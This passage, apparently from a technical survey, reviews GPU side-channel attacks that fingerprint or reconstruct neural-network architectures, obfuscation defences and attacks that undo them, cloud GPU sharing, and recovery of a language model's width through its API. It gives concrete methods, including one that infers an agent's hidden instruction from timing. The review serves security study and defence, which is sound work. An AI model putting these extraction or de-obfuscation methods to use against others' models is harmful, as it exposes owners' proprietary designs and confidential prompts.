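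The classifier used 65 features of the burst of activity that occurs when a program loads a model, including when the burst began, how it developed and how many regions of memory were active. The researchers conclude that the traces capture "machine-independent structural characteristics of the models". This is true in the sense that a large model takes longer to load than a small one on either machine. But loading also depends on how the model's files are organised and how the software reads them, and none of the 65 features identifies a layer's type or measures its size.

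The features therefore identify a known model by how it loads. If the victim loaded a private design, the spy might at most infer that it was about as large as the model the classifier named.

An attacker might also do worse than 72%. The researchers rescaled the features separately for each machine to remove differences between the two platforms. Doing this well requires recordings of several models on the victim's type of machine, but an attacker observing a single victim has traces of only one. The attacker could rent a similar machine and record the models there, but they could then also train the classifier on those recordings and wouldn't need it to transfer between providers.

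The drop from 93.7% to 72% doesn't isolate the effect of changing providers either, because the cross-provider test also used different features and a different classifier. The 72% result does show that the fingerprint still works in most cases when the machine and software version change.

### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse-grained and that customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink, the connection between the GH200's CPU and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require the spy and victim to share that connection. They argue that tenants on a server with several GH200s could still delay one another through the driver.

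The researchers have the better argument about NVLink, because they found that most of the delay came from the driver's software, so separating the physical connections wouldn't remove it. However, they tested only partitions of one GH200 and report no attack between two GH200s.

NVIDIA describes the leak as coarse, which is fair with regard to architecture, since the spy obtains a name from a list of 20. The researchers also call their results mainly coarse-grained fingerprinting. They suggest that a finer attack is possible when one of the spy's pages and one of the victim's lie in the same 2 MB region. Both pages would then share an access counter, and the spy could estimate the victim's number of accesses to within 5%. The researchers haven't used this to learn anything about a network's layers.

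Even a coarse leak can matter to a customer who wants to keep their choice of model secret. NVIDIA promotes MIG as strong isolation between users, so a customer could reasonably expect it to hide which model they run. The practical risk depends partly on whether cloud providers give partitions of one GH200 to unrelated customers.

To close both leaks, NVIDIA would have to divide the access counters among the partitions and stop one tenant's requests from delaying another's in the driver. Its virtual GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but doesn't support Arm machines such as the GH200. Even with separate drivers, tenants' requests might still delay one another in the host software that coordinates the drivers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another attack, MIGraine, that uses page faults to spy across MIG partitions even when each partition belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

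### Answer lengths and hidden settings

Once an attacker knows which model is running, the same signals can reveal how it is being used. Gu and colleagues measured how long GPT-Neo 1.3B spent decoding answers of 30 to 100 tokens and inferred the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated the combined length of prompt and answer for Gemma 3 1B with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Their victim took about 0.3 seconds per token, which gave the spy plenty of time to take readings. Both tests assumed that the model handled one request at a time. If a server combines several requests in a batch, the spy can't easily tell which length belongs to which request.

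In PolicySniff, the agent's hidden approval instruction affected the timing even when it didn't change the agent's decision. On tasks where the decision was the same under both instructions, Fu and colleagues' spy still identified the instruction 88.8% of the time.

That attack worked because the victim's software ran each selected part of the model separately. Fu and colleagues also profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which ran the selected parts together in fused kernels. It launched the same 216 kernels in each of the 360 decoding steps they recorded. They didn't attack vLLM, but a spy would presumably learn less from a sequence that stays the same whichever parts are selected.

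### When a production server leaks too little

Research prototypes often move data more steadily than production software. Song and colleagues used a spy that timed reads from main memory while the victim ran on another GPU. They tested it against vLLM with LMCache, which stores the KV cache in the CPU's memory. They ran a seven-billion-parameter model in four configurations, including one designed to force constant transfers, and scored how well the spy could distinguish active periods from idle ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all four scores were between 0.495 and 0.497.

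The server's traffic to main memory peaked at 8.47 GB/s but came in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with long gaps between them. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the researchers found no detectable signal when traffic averaged less than about 2 GB/s. Above that, the signal became stronger as the traffic became more continuous. The 2 GB/s limit comes from a single series of measurements on one machine, so it is only a rough guide.

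Other serving software can exceed it. When Song and colleagues used SGLang to keep part of a model's weights in CPU memory, the GPU sent about 6 GB/s back to CPU memory almost continuously. The spy's estimates of answer length then had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the true lengths. SGLang ran on a different server from vLLM, so the comparison doesn't prove that the bursts alone protected the production system.

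## Changing how a network executes to hide its design

Partitions, equal time slices and restricted counters depend on whoever runs the machine. The owner of a network can act alone by obfuscating it: changing how it executes while keeping its output the same or nearly the same. The GPU then runs different kernels, so an attacker who analyses the trace should reconstruct the wrong architecture. Some papers call this decoy architecture a mask.

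Published tests show that obfuscation can mislead an attacker who doesn't expect it. The evidence that it works against an attacker who prepares for it is much weaker. Almost all the evidence comes from profiler measurements rather than from spy processes running on the same GPU.

### How extra work can leave the answer unchanged

One simple change is to give a layer extra channels that always contain zero. *ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) does this by setting all the weights that produce the new channels to zero. The next layer's weights for those channels can then have any value.

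Take a tiny network with two inputs, a layer of two channels and one output, using invented weights:

| | Original | Widened |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| First channel | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 |
| Second channel | 1×3 − 1×1 = 2 | 1×3 − 1×1 = 2 |
| Added channel | None | 0×3 + 0×1 = 0 |
| Output | 1×7 + 4×2 = 15 | 1×7 + 4×2 + 5×0 = 15 |
| Multiplications | 6 | 9 |

The output is still 15, but the GPU does 50% more multiplications because it multiplies by zero like any other number.

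In VGG-16, an owner could widen the second convolution from 64 to 80 output channels. That layer would do 2.31 billion multiply-adds instead of 1.85 billion, and its output would grow from 12.8 to 16.1 MB. The third convolution would also do a quarter more work because it would read 80 channels. The whole network would do about 4.5% more arithmetic. An attacker who measured the second convolution accurately would conclude that it has 80 channels.

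However, the zeros exist only in the owner's copy. An attacker who trains a network with 80 channels will probably end up with useful weights in all of them, so the stolen design may perform at least as well as the original.

### NeurObfuscator's eight changes

The best-known tool of this kind is *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021), which combines eight changes. Six alter the network's code, one (selective fusion) alters how the TVM compiler combines operations, and one (schedule modification) alters how a compiled kernel divides its work.

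| Change | What the GPU does differently | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Layer widening | Computes extra channels | They duplicate existing channels, and adjusted weights in the next layer compensate |
| Layer branching | Runs two or four smaller layers instead of one | Joining or adding their outputs gives the original output |
| Layer deepening | Runs an extra layer after an existing one | The extra layer returns its input unchanged |
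| Layer skipping | Runs an extra layer and adds its result to the existing output | The result is always zero |
| Kernel widening | Uses larger convolution filters | The added weights are zero |
| Dummy addition | Adds an array of zeros to a layer's output | Adding zero changes nothing |
| Selective fusion | Runs some operations separately that the compiler would normally fuse | The operations are the same |
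| Schedule modification | Processes the data in blocks of a different size | The calculation is the same |

All eight preserve the network's function in exact arithmetic. But branching and schedule modification can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and rounding may then alter the last digits of the result.

Layer deepening works only with certain activation functions. The function runs once before the inserted layer and again after it, so applying it twice must give the same result as applying it once. ReLU meets this condition because its output is never negative, and it leaves non-negative numbers unchanged.

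The changes also slow execution by different amounts. Splitting a convolution into four adds three convolutions and a joining operation, and slows that layer by 38–49%. Deepening adds only one convolution but slows the layer by 39–89%, and skipping slows it by 70–130%. Preventing fusion slows execution by about 15%. An owner who wants to keep the network fast can therefore limit these changes to selected layers.

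*NNReArch* (2022) uses an idea similar to schedule modification on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reprogram. It reschedules each operation to change the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The owner can choose a balanced mode or a slower one that prioritizes security.

### Searching within a time budget

The number of possible combinations is far too large to test them all, so NeurObfuscator uses a genetic algorithm. The owner first sets a budget, such as 2% more running time. The search then works as follows:

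1. The tool generates 16 random combinations of changes.
2. It runs each obfuscated network under a profiler and records the trace and running time.
3. It applies extraction models similar to DeepSniffer's to each trace and calculates the layer error rate.
4. It keeps the combinations with the best scores, mixes them and makes random alterations to produce new ones.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the scores stop improving, usually after about 20 rounds.

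The score rewards a high error rate and penalises any departure from the time budget:

score = average layer error rate / (ε + ((T − (1 + B) × T*) / T*)²)

T* is the original running time, T is the new one, B is the budget and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score falls whether the new running time is above or below what the budget allows, so the search tends to use the whole budget.

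NeurObfuscator searches separately for changes that hide the sequence of layers and changes that hide their dimensions. It uses branching, deepening, skipping and selective fusion to hide the sequence, and the other four changes to hide the dimensions.

Li and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. They trained five extraction models for each level on random networks, and measured these error rates before any obfuscation:

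| What the attacker knows about each kernel | Layer error rate, small images (CIFAR-10) | Layer error rate, larger images (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 |
| Running time and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 |
| Running time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0–0.013 | 0–0.004 |

The traces came from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler on a GTX 1660 and an RTX 3090. The paper suggests that a context-switching spy like MoSConS could give an attacker the highest level of knowledge, but the experiments didn't include a spy.

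### What the attack recovered

In the most widely quoted result, NeurObfuscator raised the layer error rate for ResNet-18 to 2.44, equivalent to 44 corrections in a sequence of 18 layers. It added only 2% to the network's running time. The attackers had the highest level of knowledge, and their extraction models had made almost no errors on unprotected networks.

An empty sequence would have an error rate of 1, so this prediction was worse than no answer. A network with a rate of 2.4 isn't necessarily better hidden than one with a rate of 1.2, since the higher rate may only reflect extra wrong layers in the prediction.

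The tool could also disguise a layer's dimensions. In one example, a convolution from VGG-19 had 64 input and 128 output channels, but the attack's estimates were 207 and 93 after the tool modified it. The modification increased that layer's running time by 2%.

An important limit of these tests is that the extraction models were trained only on ordinary networks, without any obfuscated traces. Li and colleagues left for future work the question of how accurate an attacker's network would be if it were built from the misleading trace.

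### An attacker who has the obfuscation tool

Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroUnlock*, addressed both points. NeurObfuscator's code is public, so an attacker can generate any number of networks in original and obfuscated form. NeuroUnlock trains a translation model on these pairs. The attacker extracts the obfuscated layer sequence from the victim's trace, and the model converts it back into the original.

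The researchers also proposed a defence called ReDLock, which chooses changes at random so that the translator has no regular pattern to learn. For each layer, it applies branching, skipping and deepening with a probability of 50% each. It generates 20 versions and keeps the one that misleads the extraction model most.

They tested both defences on an RTX 2080 Ti, with VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 as victims:

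| Defence | Layer error rate before translation | Layer error rate after translation | Running time compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | About 2 times |

On 200 random networks, translation reduced NeurObfuscator's error rate even further, from 0.62 to 0.20. Randomness makes the changes harder to undo, but a doubled running time is a serious drawback for a service that processes many requests.

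NeurObfuscator also performed much worse here than in the ResNet-18 result, with a lower error rate and a far greater slowdown. This suggests that an owner shouldn't expect an error rate of 2.44 for 2% more time on every network, though it doesn't disprove the earlier figures, because the networks and GPU were different.

Ahmadi and colleagues then trained three versions of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The original design reached about 70% accuracy, and the design that NeuroUnlock recovered was only 1.4% less accurate. The obfuscated design stayed near 10%, which is no better than guessing. This failure protects the owner at first, but the attacker can infer from it that the trace was misleading.

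Hiding the architecture didn't stop adversarial examples either. Images designed to fool a public ResNet-34 also fooled the VGG-11 victim 88% of the time. With the architecture NeuroUnlock recovered, the best success rate was 75%, so in this test the attacker could have done better without a side channel.

### Noise that an attacker can subtract

Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) argue more broadly against obfuscation in *NeuroPlug*, which studies dedicated neural-network chips where the attacker can watch the memory bus directly. If a layer's true traffic is X and the defence adds noise N, the attacker measures X + N. Averaging repeated measurements removes random noise that has an average of zero.

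Noise with a fixed average only shifts the result, so an attacker who knows the average can subtract it. In one example, the defence adds an average of 22,400 to the traffic of VGG-16's first layer, a number the attacker could learn from an insider or from the chip's design. Shrivastava and Sarangi invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

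They report breaking every defence they examined, including NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, with at most 60,000 runs of the network. Their own design also compresses the data, which multiplies the traffic by a varying factor, and it makes the noise settings part of a replaceable key. The design requires a new chip, so it doesn't help someone who rents a GPU.

Not all the attacks they describe work on shared GPUs, where a spy can't see addresses on the memory bus. Repeated measurement does, because an obfuscated network normally runs the same altered kernels every time. But it only gives the spy a clearer trace of the obfuscated network, and the spy still has to work out which layers the owner added.

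### Making the copied design perform badly

Zhou and colleagues instead criticise NeurObfuscator because a mask can differ greatly from the original and still be a good architecture. In one of their examples, the victim had an accuracy of 77.2%, while a mask with a different structure reached 93.02% after training, so an attacker who recovered the mask could have trained a more accurate network than the victim.

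ObfuNAS therefore searches for a mask that trains badly. It can use seven changes, including adding shortcuts between layers. The owner's network multiplies the data on these shortcuts by zero, but an attacker who copies the architecture doesn't know that, so the shortcuts interfere with training the copy.

Zhou and colleagues compared masks from the two tools without limiting how much arithmetic they could add. The figures in brackets give each mask's arithmetic as a multiple of the victim's:

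| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ObfuNAS mask | NeurObfuscator mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest AlphaNet (ImageNet) | 77.78% | 77.41% (1.31) | 77.96% (1.68) |
| A network from NAS-Bench-101 (CIFAR-10) | 89.63% | 87.02% (1.14) | 91.73% (4.26) |
| A network from NAS-Bench-301 (CIFAR-10) | 94.69% | 93.68% (1.20) | 95.65% (1.06) |

The comparison left out NeurObfuscator's compiler and scheduling changes, but it still supports the claim that a large structural difference doesn't make a stolen design useless. It is less convincing as evidence for ObfuNAS, whose masks were at most 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the victim and, for AlphaNet, about as accurate. Zhou and colleagues reply that even one point matters in the search for better architectures. That is reasonable for a company competing for the best result, but an attacker who only wants a good network would probably accept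 the loss.

The experiment also didn't measure any side-channel traces, because it assumed that the attacker recovers the mask perfectly. The defence depends on this seemingly generous assumption. A spy that recovers only the order of layers might leave out the connections that were supposed to make the copy worse.

The masks in this study trained well, but the obfuscated VGG-11 didn't train at all. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and the VGG-11 test stopped after 30 passes through the data. Obfuscated designs seem to vary too much in how well they perform after training for an owner to rely on one without testing it.

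### Making layers look alike

The NeuroUnlock researchers later proposed *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), a defence meant to make a network's layers hard to distinguish from one another. The tool measures the standard deviations of the kernels' running times, memory reads and memory writes, and searches for changes that reduce the sum of these deviations.

Suppose a network runs four kernels that take 10, 2, 2 and 2 ms. The standard deviation of these times is 4 ms. If the owner splits the longest kernel into four that take 2.5 ms each, the standard deviation falls to 0.27 ms, and an observer can no longer identify the large layer from running times alone.

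The running times of layers are harder to even out in real networks. For ResNet-20, DNN-Alias reduced their standard deviation by only 32%. The extraction model still made many more errors. On the same four types of victim as in the NeuroUnlock tests, its average layer error rate rose from 0.05 to 1.8. After NeuroUnlock's translation, the rate was still 0.9, and the recovered VGG-11 was 10% less accurate than the original. DNN-Alias increased running time by about 40%.

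The search doesn't depend on any particular extraction model, which is an advantage over NeurObfuscator. The researchers also describe it as independent of the hardware. It does run each candidate under a profiler, but it doesn't require training an extraction model for every type of GPU.

The paper does not report a test against an attacker who retrains the model that reads the traces on traces from DNN-Alias. NeuroUnlock retrains the translator that works on the extracted sequence, but its trace-reading model has learned only from ordinary networks. Most of the 1.8 error rate came from that model misreading the traces, since the obfuscated networks differed from the originals by only 0.1. If a retrained model read most layers correctly, the result would already be close to the original network, though the similarity of the traces would make this harder.

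### Adding memory traffic from another program

Sometimes the owner can't or doesn't want to change the network. *AdvProtego* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposed running a second program alongside the network to produce misleading memory traffic. The second program needs only ordinary user permissions.

The method uses adversarial examples to mislead the attacker's extraction model. The defender trains a stand-in for that model, then calculates which additional reads and writes would mislead the stand-in most. Small GPU kernels perform these reads and writes at chosen moments. The defender can aim to make the sequence the attacker infers as different as possible from the true one, or to steer the attacker towards a particular architecture that performs badly.

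On an RTX 4080 with ImageNet, the first goal produced a layer error rate of 1.57. With the second goal, the network the attacker extracted was 10.3% less accurate than the victim. The victim's running time increased by 0.09%, far less than with DNN-Alias or ReDLock.

Yan and colleagues also list a 1% loss of accuracy for networks protected by ObfuNAS. This is probably a misreading, since ObfuNAS preserves the victim's output, and its paper reports losses of this size only for the attacker's copy.

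The defence adds so little overhead that it may not be robust. In the GPU experiments, the researchers limited the added reads and writes to 1 KB, while VGG-16's second convolution moves at least 25.8 MB, about 25,000 times as much. If such a small change can mislead an extraction model, the model must depend on very precise readings. An attacker might remove the effect by rounding each reading to the nearest 100 KB.

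The defence doesn't directly target a spy that measures only how long kernels run, because Yan and colleagues considered these times too difficult to manipulate and left them unchanged. The second program also has to add its traffic at the right moment, but under time slicing it could run only between the victim's turns.

### What a spy would notice

The extraction tests for NeurObfuscator, ReDLock, DNN-Alias and AdvProtego all used profilers. Li and colleagues defend this choice as the worst case, because a real attacker's trace would be noisier. That is a fair argument about the attacker's chances, but it doesn't show that the defence changes anything a real attacker can measure.

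Splitting a layer can add overhead while making little difference to a spy that times the GPU's scheduler. On the hypothetical GPU used earlier, VGG-16's second convolution fills about six time slices. If the owner splits it into two smaller convolutions, each fills about three. The profiler records an additional layer, but the spy still gets about six readings close to the maximum.

The outcome may differ for a spy that reads performance counters, because splitting a layer also changes its memory traffic. Testing this would require running MoSConS or a similar spy next to an obfuscated victim, and none of these studies did so.

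### Fingerprinting an obfuscated network

The studies measured protection against reconstruction but not against fingerprinting. An attacker who has profiled only ordinary networks might well misidentify an obfuscated one, because methods such as InferNet rely on the total time in particular kernels, which obfuscation can change. But the attacker could run the obfuscation tool several times on every candidate and add the results to the profiles. With 20 candidates, this would take much less work than learning to reverse the changes for any possible network.

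A small time budget also limits how well a defense can disguise a network's running time. VGG-19 does about 27% more arithmetic than VGG-16. If running time roughly follows arithmetic, a defense would have to slow VGG-16 by about a quarter to make it look like VGG-19 to a spy that times each pass, so 2% more time isn't enough.

Changing how the network executes each time it starts would make old profiles less useful. Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* suggests using a compiler to make these changes. In its tests, 500 rounds of optimisation with TVM reduced the fidelity of an attack like DeepSniffer by up to about 43%.

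But the compiler would need a source of variation. When Li and colleagues ran TVM's tuner on a convolution for 200, 400 and 800 trials, it chose the same schedule each time.

### Tests on transformers

Research on obfuscation has concentrated on image networks. NeuroUnlock left transformers for future work, and AdvProtego's GPU tests used image classifiers. Mindgard tested RoBERTa, a transformer for text, but with ordinary compiler optimisation rather than changes designed to hide the architecture.

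Many of the changes should still work. For example, an owner can split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones as easily as they can split a convolution. Layer deepening needs an adjustment, because many transformers use activation functions that change their input again when applied a second time. Zhou and colleagues solved this for one such function, swish, in an image network. In the added layers, they replaced it with a "fake swish" that performs similar operations but returns its input unchanged.

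The number of blocks would be harder to hide. *Energon* inferred the number of layers and attention heads in language and vision transformers from power and temperature readings. If the owner split operations the same way in every block, the pattern would still repeat, and an attacker could count the blocks. The owner could add a dummy block whose output is always zero, but in a model with 32 blocks, each dummy would add about 3% to the computation, so even one would exceed a 2% budget. Its weights would also take up GPU memory.

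*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) is a defence for language models that protects their weights rather than their design. It shuffles and scatters the weights of Llama and Qwen models in GPU memory, which is meant to stop attackers who copy the memory or intercept data on the PCIe link from reassembling the weights. It doesn't modify the kernels and adds very little running time, so a spy that identifies models by their kernel launches would probably still recognise a protected model.

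## What the leaked information is worth in practice

The attacks that work best on shared GPUs identify the victim's model from a list of about 20. This gives the attacker only a few bits of information, and the result is unreliable if the victim may be running a model that isn't on the list. It can still help with later attacks, but the attacker first has to share a GPU with a victim worth spying on. Cloud providers' documents suggest that strangers are most likely to share GPUs at the cheap end of the market. For some commercial language models, researchers learned part of the architecture just by sending queries.

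### How many bits a name conveys

Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit if yes and no are equally likely. Correctly identifying one of N equally likely candidates conveys log2(N) bits, which is about 4.3 bits for a list of 20. Doubling the list to 40 would add one more bit.

A classifier that makes mistakes conveys less. If it is wrong a fraction e of the time, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the least it can convey:

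information ≥ log2(N) − H(e) − e × log2(N − 1)

H(e), the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, equals −e × log2(e) − (1 − e) × log2(1 − e). For 20 candidates and an error rate of 6%, the minimum is 4.32 − 0.33 − 0.25 = 3.7 bits. The table applies the formula to earlier results, treating F1 scores as approximate accuracies.

| Test with 20 candidates | Correct answers | Information conveyed, at least |
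|---|---|---|
| Timing the scheduler, no background programs | 94% | 3.7 bits |
| Timing page migration, trained at one provider and tested at another | 72% | 2.3 bits |
| Timing the scheduler, worst mismatch in background programs | 50% | 1.2 bits |

These figures assume that the attacker initially considered every candidate equally likely. If half of all victims ran one popular model and the rest were split equally among the other 19, even a perfect identification would provide only 3.1 bits on average.

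Bits measure how much the attacker learns, not how useful it is, since even a short name can lead to a full published design.

### When the victim is not on the list

The scores in the table come from tests in which every victim ran one of the 20 candidate architectures. On a real shared GPU, many victims will run a different architecture, and the classifier will misidentify it.

Suppose an attacker observes 1,000 victims with a classifier that is right 94% of the time for networks on its list. The share of victims on the list makes an enormous difference:

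| | 800 victims on the list | 200 victims on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names | 752 | 188 |
| Wrong names for listed networks | 48 | 12 |
| Wrong names for unlisted networks | 200 | 800 |
| Chance that a given name is right | 75% | 19% |

Some names would be even less reliable. In the second case, if the 200 listed victims are spread evenly, ten of them run VGG-16. If a quarter of the unlisted networks resemble VGG-16 more than any other candidate, the classifier would output "VGG-16" about 210 times and be right about nine times, or less than 5%.

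An attacker could set the classifier to give no answer when its confidence is low. If this removed 90% of the answers for unlisted networks and 10% of those for listed ones, 65% of the remaining answers would be right. But these rates are invented, and a private variation on VGG-16 would be much harder to reject than an entirely different design.

### Narrowing a design space

Reconstruction can reveal far more. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) attacked networks running on a CPU and counted the architectures that still fit the evidence. For VGG-16, the attack cut the number from 5.4 trillion to 16 in the best case, a gain of about 38 bits of information.

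The result depends heavily on the victim's math library and on the type of cache attack. Prime and probe works without shared data. Flush and reload is more precise, but it requires the spy and the victim to share a copy of the library's code in memory. Yan and colleagues note that most cloud providers disable the feature that allows this sharing.

| Library and attack | Architectures left for VGG-16 | Architectures left for ResNet-50 |
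|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | More than 5.4 trillion | More than 6 × 10^46 |
| OpenBLAS, either attack | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, flush and reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL, prime and probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

The last figure is still far too large for an attacker to try every candidate. MKL handles small matrices with a special method that prime and probe couldn't trace, and two of ResNet-50's four modules contain many such matrices.

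The starting number for VGG-16 is also somewhat artificial. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers, and they counted only the five distinct convolutions. Each could have any of 32 filter counts and any of 11 filter sizes, which gives 352 combinations per convolution and about 5.4 trillion (352^5) in total. But few designers would consider a 10×10 filter. If the attacker expected one of four common filter counts and one of four common sizes for each convolution, there would be about a million possibilities. Narrowing these to 16 would convey 16 bits, which is less than if the attacker started from 5.4 trillion but nearly four times as much as correctly picking one item from a list of 20.

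An attacker can then train the remaining candidates and compare them with the victim. Yan and colleagues assumed that training each network takes two days on one GPU at $3 an hour, or $144. Training the 16 candidates for VGG-16 would cost about $2,300, and the 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000. Training 6,144 candidates would cost more than $884,000.

These sums may overstate what the attacker has to spend. The researchers also write that the remaining candidates have the same hyperparameters as the victim or very similar ones, and so perform similarly. An attacker who just wants a good network could train only one of them.

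The spy process in *Cache Telepathy* inferred the dimensions of each matrix by counting the blocks into which the library divides it. The timing attacks on shared GPUs don't provide such a direct measure of these dimensions.

### Who shares a GPU with whom

By default, Kubernetes assigns a whole GPU to one container, even if the container needs only a fraction of it, according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* (GKE is Google's Kubernetes service). Under this default, a spy in another container can't run anything on the victim's GPU.

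GKE customers can choose to share instead, with up to 48 containers taking turns on one GPU. Google Cloud's *Share GPUs across workloads with GPU time-sharing* advises them to share only among workloads "in the same trust boundary". These workloads will usually belong to one organisation, but the customer decides where the boundary lies. A university might put all its students inside it, and a small AI company might run its own customers' code on one shared cluster.

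Google also recommends combining MIG with time slicing or MPS to keep GPUs busy. In its example, 21 containers share one GPU, with three in each of seven partitions. Each container then shares its partition with two others, and Fu and colleagues' timing spy succeeded when it shared a partition with its victim.

Strangers are more likely to meet when a provider rents out fractions of a GPU as separate virtual machines:

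- AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) offers as little as one-eighth of an NVIDIA L4, with 3 GB of GPU memory.
- Microsoft Azure's *Choose the right size for your workload* describes machines with one-sixth of an A10.
- Google Cloud has introduced fractional machines based on a Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000.

AWS doesn't specify in its announcement whether other customers can use the rest of the GPU. Azure promises each machine a "strong, hardware-backed security boundary", which would matter most if the neighbouring machines belonged to other customers.

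These small machines limit what a spy could find. One-eighth of an L4 can hold VGG-16, or a language model with a billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. A model with three billion parameters would not fit, because its weights alone would need 6 GB. AWS suggests using the machines for remote workstations, machine-learning research and game streaming.

Customers who rent more hardware usually get it to themselves. According to NVIDIA, Azure virtual machines with whole GPUs use them in pass-through mode, which gives the virtual machine direct control of the card. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists GB200 systems that customers can rent only in groups of 36 to 72 GPUs. A company that trains or serves a large model on such a group presumably doesn't share its GPUs with other customers, but an employee could still spy on another team's model if the company lets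 several teams share a GPU.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues write that users who may not trust one another frequently share platforms like the GH200. The rental documents suggest this isn't true of the largest systems, but they don't show who uses neighbouring MIG partitions on a single GH200.

AWS describes its side-channel protections in more detail for CPUs. According to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers' machines never run on the same CPU core at the same time. Some low-cost machines take turns on a core, and AWS clears the previous machine's traces at each switch. Time slicing on a GPU leaves traces in the L2 cache, which MoSConS exploited. The document doesn't discuss GPUs, but it explains that customers can choose not to share a physical server with other customers.

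An attacker can also share a GPU with a stranger more easily than with a chosen victim. Suppose a provider splits 500 GPUs into eighths and assigns customers to these slices at random. The victim's slice shares a GPU with seven of the 3,999 others, so an attacker who rented 100 of those would have about a 16% chance of sharing the victim's GPU. The spy's measurements also don't identify the victim, so the attacker would need another way to know whose network it was.

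### How an architecture could help an attacker

Yan and colleagues list three kinds of attack that start from a known architecture:

- In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to the victim and trains a substitute with the same architecture on the answers.
- In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's, was in the training data. The attacker trains several networks of the same design and learns how they respond to familiar and unfamiliar records.
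- In hyperparameter stealing, the attacker first extracts approximate weights and then infers how the owner trained the network, including the loss function.

Without the architecture, the attacker would have to repeat the training for many candidate designs. Yan and colleagues argue that this makes model extraction infeasible, and that it could also make membership inference less accurate because badly matched candidates add misleading results.

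An exact match to the victim's architecture is probably not essential, because the attacker can also train a different architecture to imitate the victim's answers. For adversarial images, DeepSniffer's recovered layer sequence helped considerably, but in the NeuroUnlock experiment a public ResNet-34 worked better than the recovered design.

Knowing which public model a victim uses can help an attacker more than knowing its architecture. If the victim uses the released weights, the attacker can download the identical network and search for inputs that fool it without querying the victim. Published weaknesses of that model will also apply. If the victim has fine-tuned the model, the downloaded copy is less exact but may still be a good substitute. A company with no secret design may therefore still have a reason to hide which public model it uses.

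A trace might also help identify the victim's software, since InferNet's measurements depended on the framework as well as the network. An attacker who recognised an outdated program could look up its known security flaws. This is only a possibility, because the experiments on shared GPUs identified models but not software versions.

For companies at the frontier, a model's architecture may be a trade secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Google withheld the sizes and architectures of GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and that OpenAI cited competition and safety. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes protecting trade secrets as a reason for companies to offer their models only through paid interfaces. A competitor that learned a successful design could avoid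 many failed experiments, though it would still have to train its own model.

### Why many victims can treat the risk as low priority

The harms above are mostly potential. In the GPU experiments described here, the researchers ran the victim networks themselves, so the results show that these attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

An attack succeeds only if the attacker reaches the victim's GPU, the victim's network is on the attacker's list, and the attack identifies it correctly. In the invented examples above, the first two conditions have chances of 16% and 20%. With the 72% accuracy measured across two providers, the attacker would get the right name in about 2% of attempts. The attacker can improve these odds by accepting any victim, building a longer list or profiling the victim's exact type of GPU, but each makes the attack less targeted or more expensive.

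An attacker who correctly identifies a model still doesn't have its private weights, and a company that fine-tunes a public model has usually put most of its effort into those weights and the data used to train them. NVIDIA also treated these leaks as minor in 2018 and in its reply to *PAGE404*.

The risk is more serious for an organisation that runs small models on the same GPU as untrusted programs and would be harmed if someone learned which models it used. Such an organisation can avoid the risk by renting a whole GPU, which costs more.

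### Learning a model's width through its public interface

Carlini and colleagues recovered one hyperparameter of several commercial language models through the application programming interface (API) that customers use to send prompts and receive answers, without running anything on the victim's hardware.

The hyperparameter was the hidden dimension, or width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token between its blocks. The last layer multiplies these numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can't vary freely because a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the hidden dimension is usually only a few thousand.

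A tiny model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two illustrates this, with invented weights:

| Hidden numbers | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 4 and 3 | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third row of scores is the sum of the first two. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. An observer who sees only the scores can count the independent rows and conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

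The method is the same for a large model. The attacker collects the scores for more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions, then counts the independent directions, ignoring tiny differences caused by rounding. The estimate was within one of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

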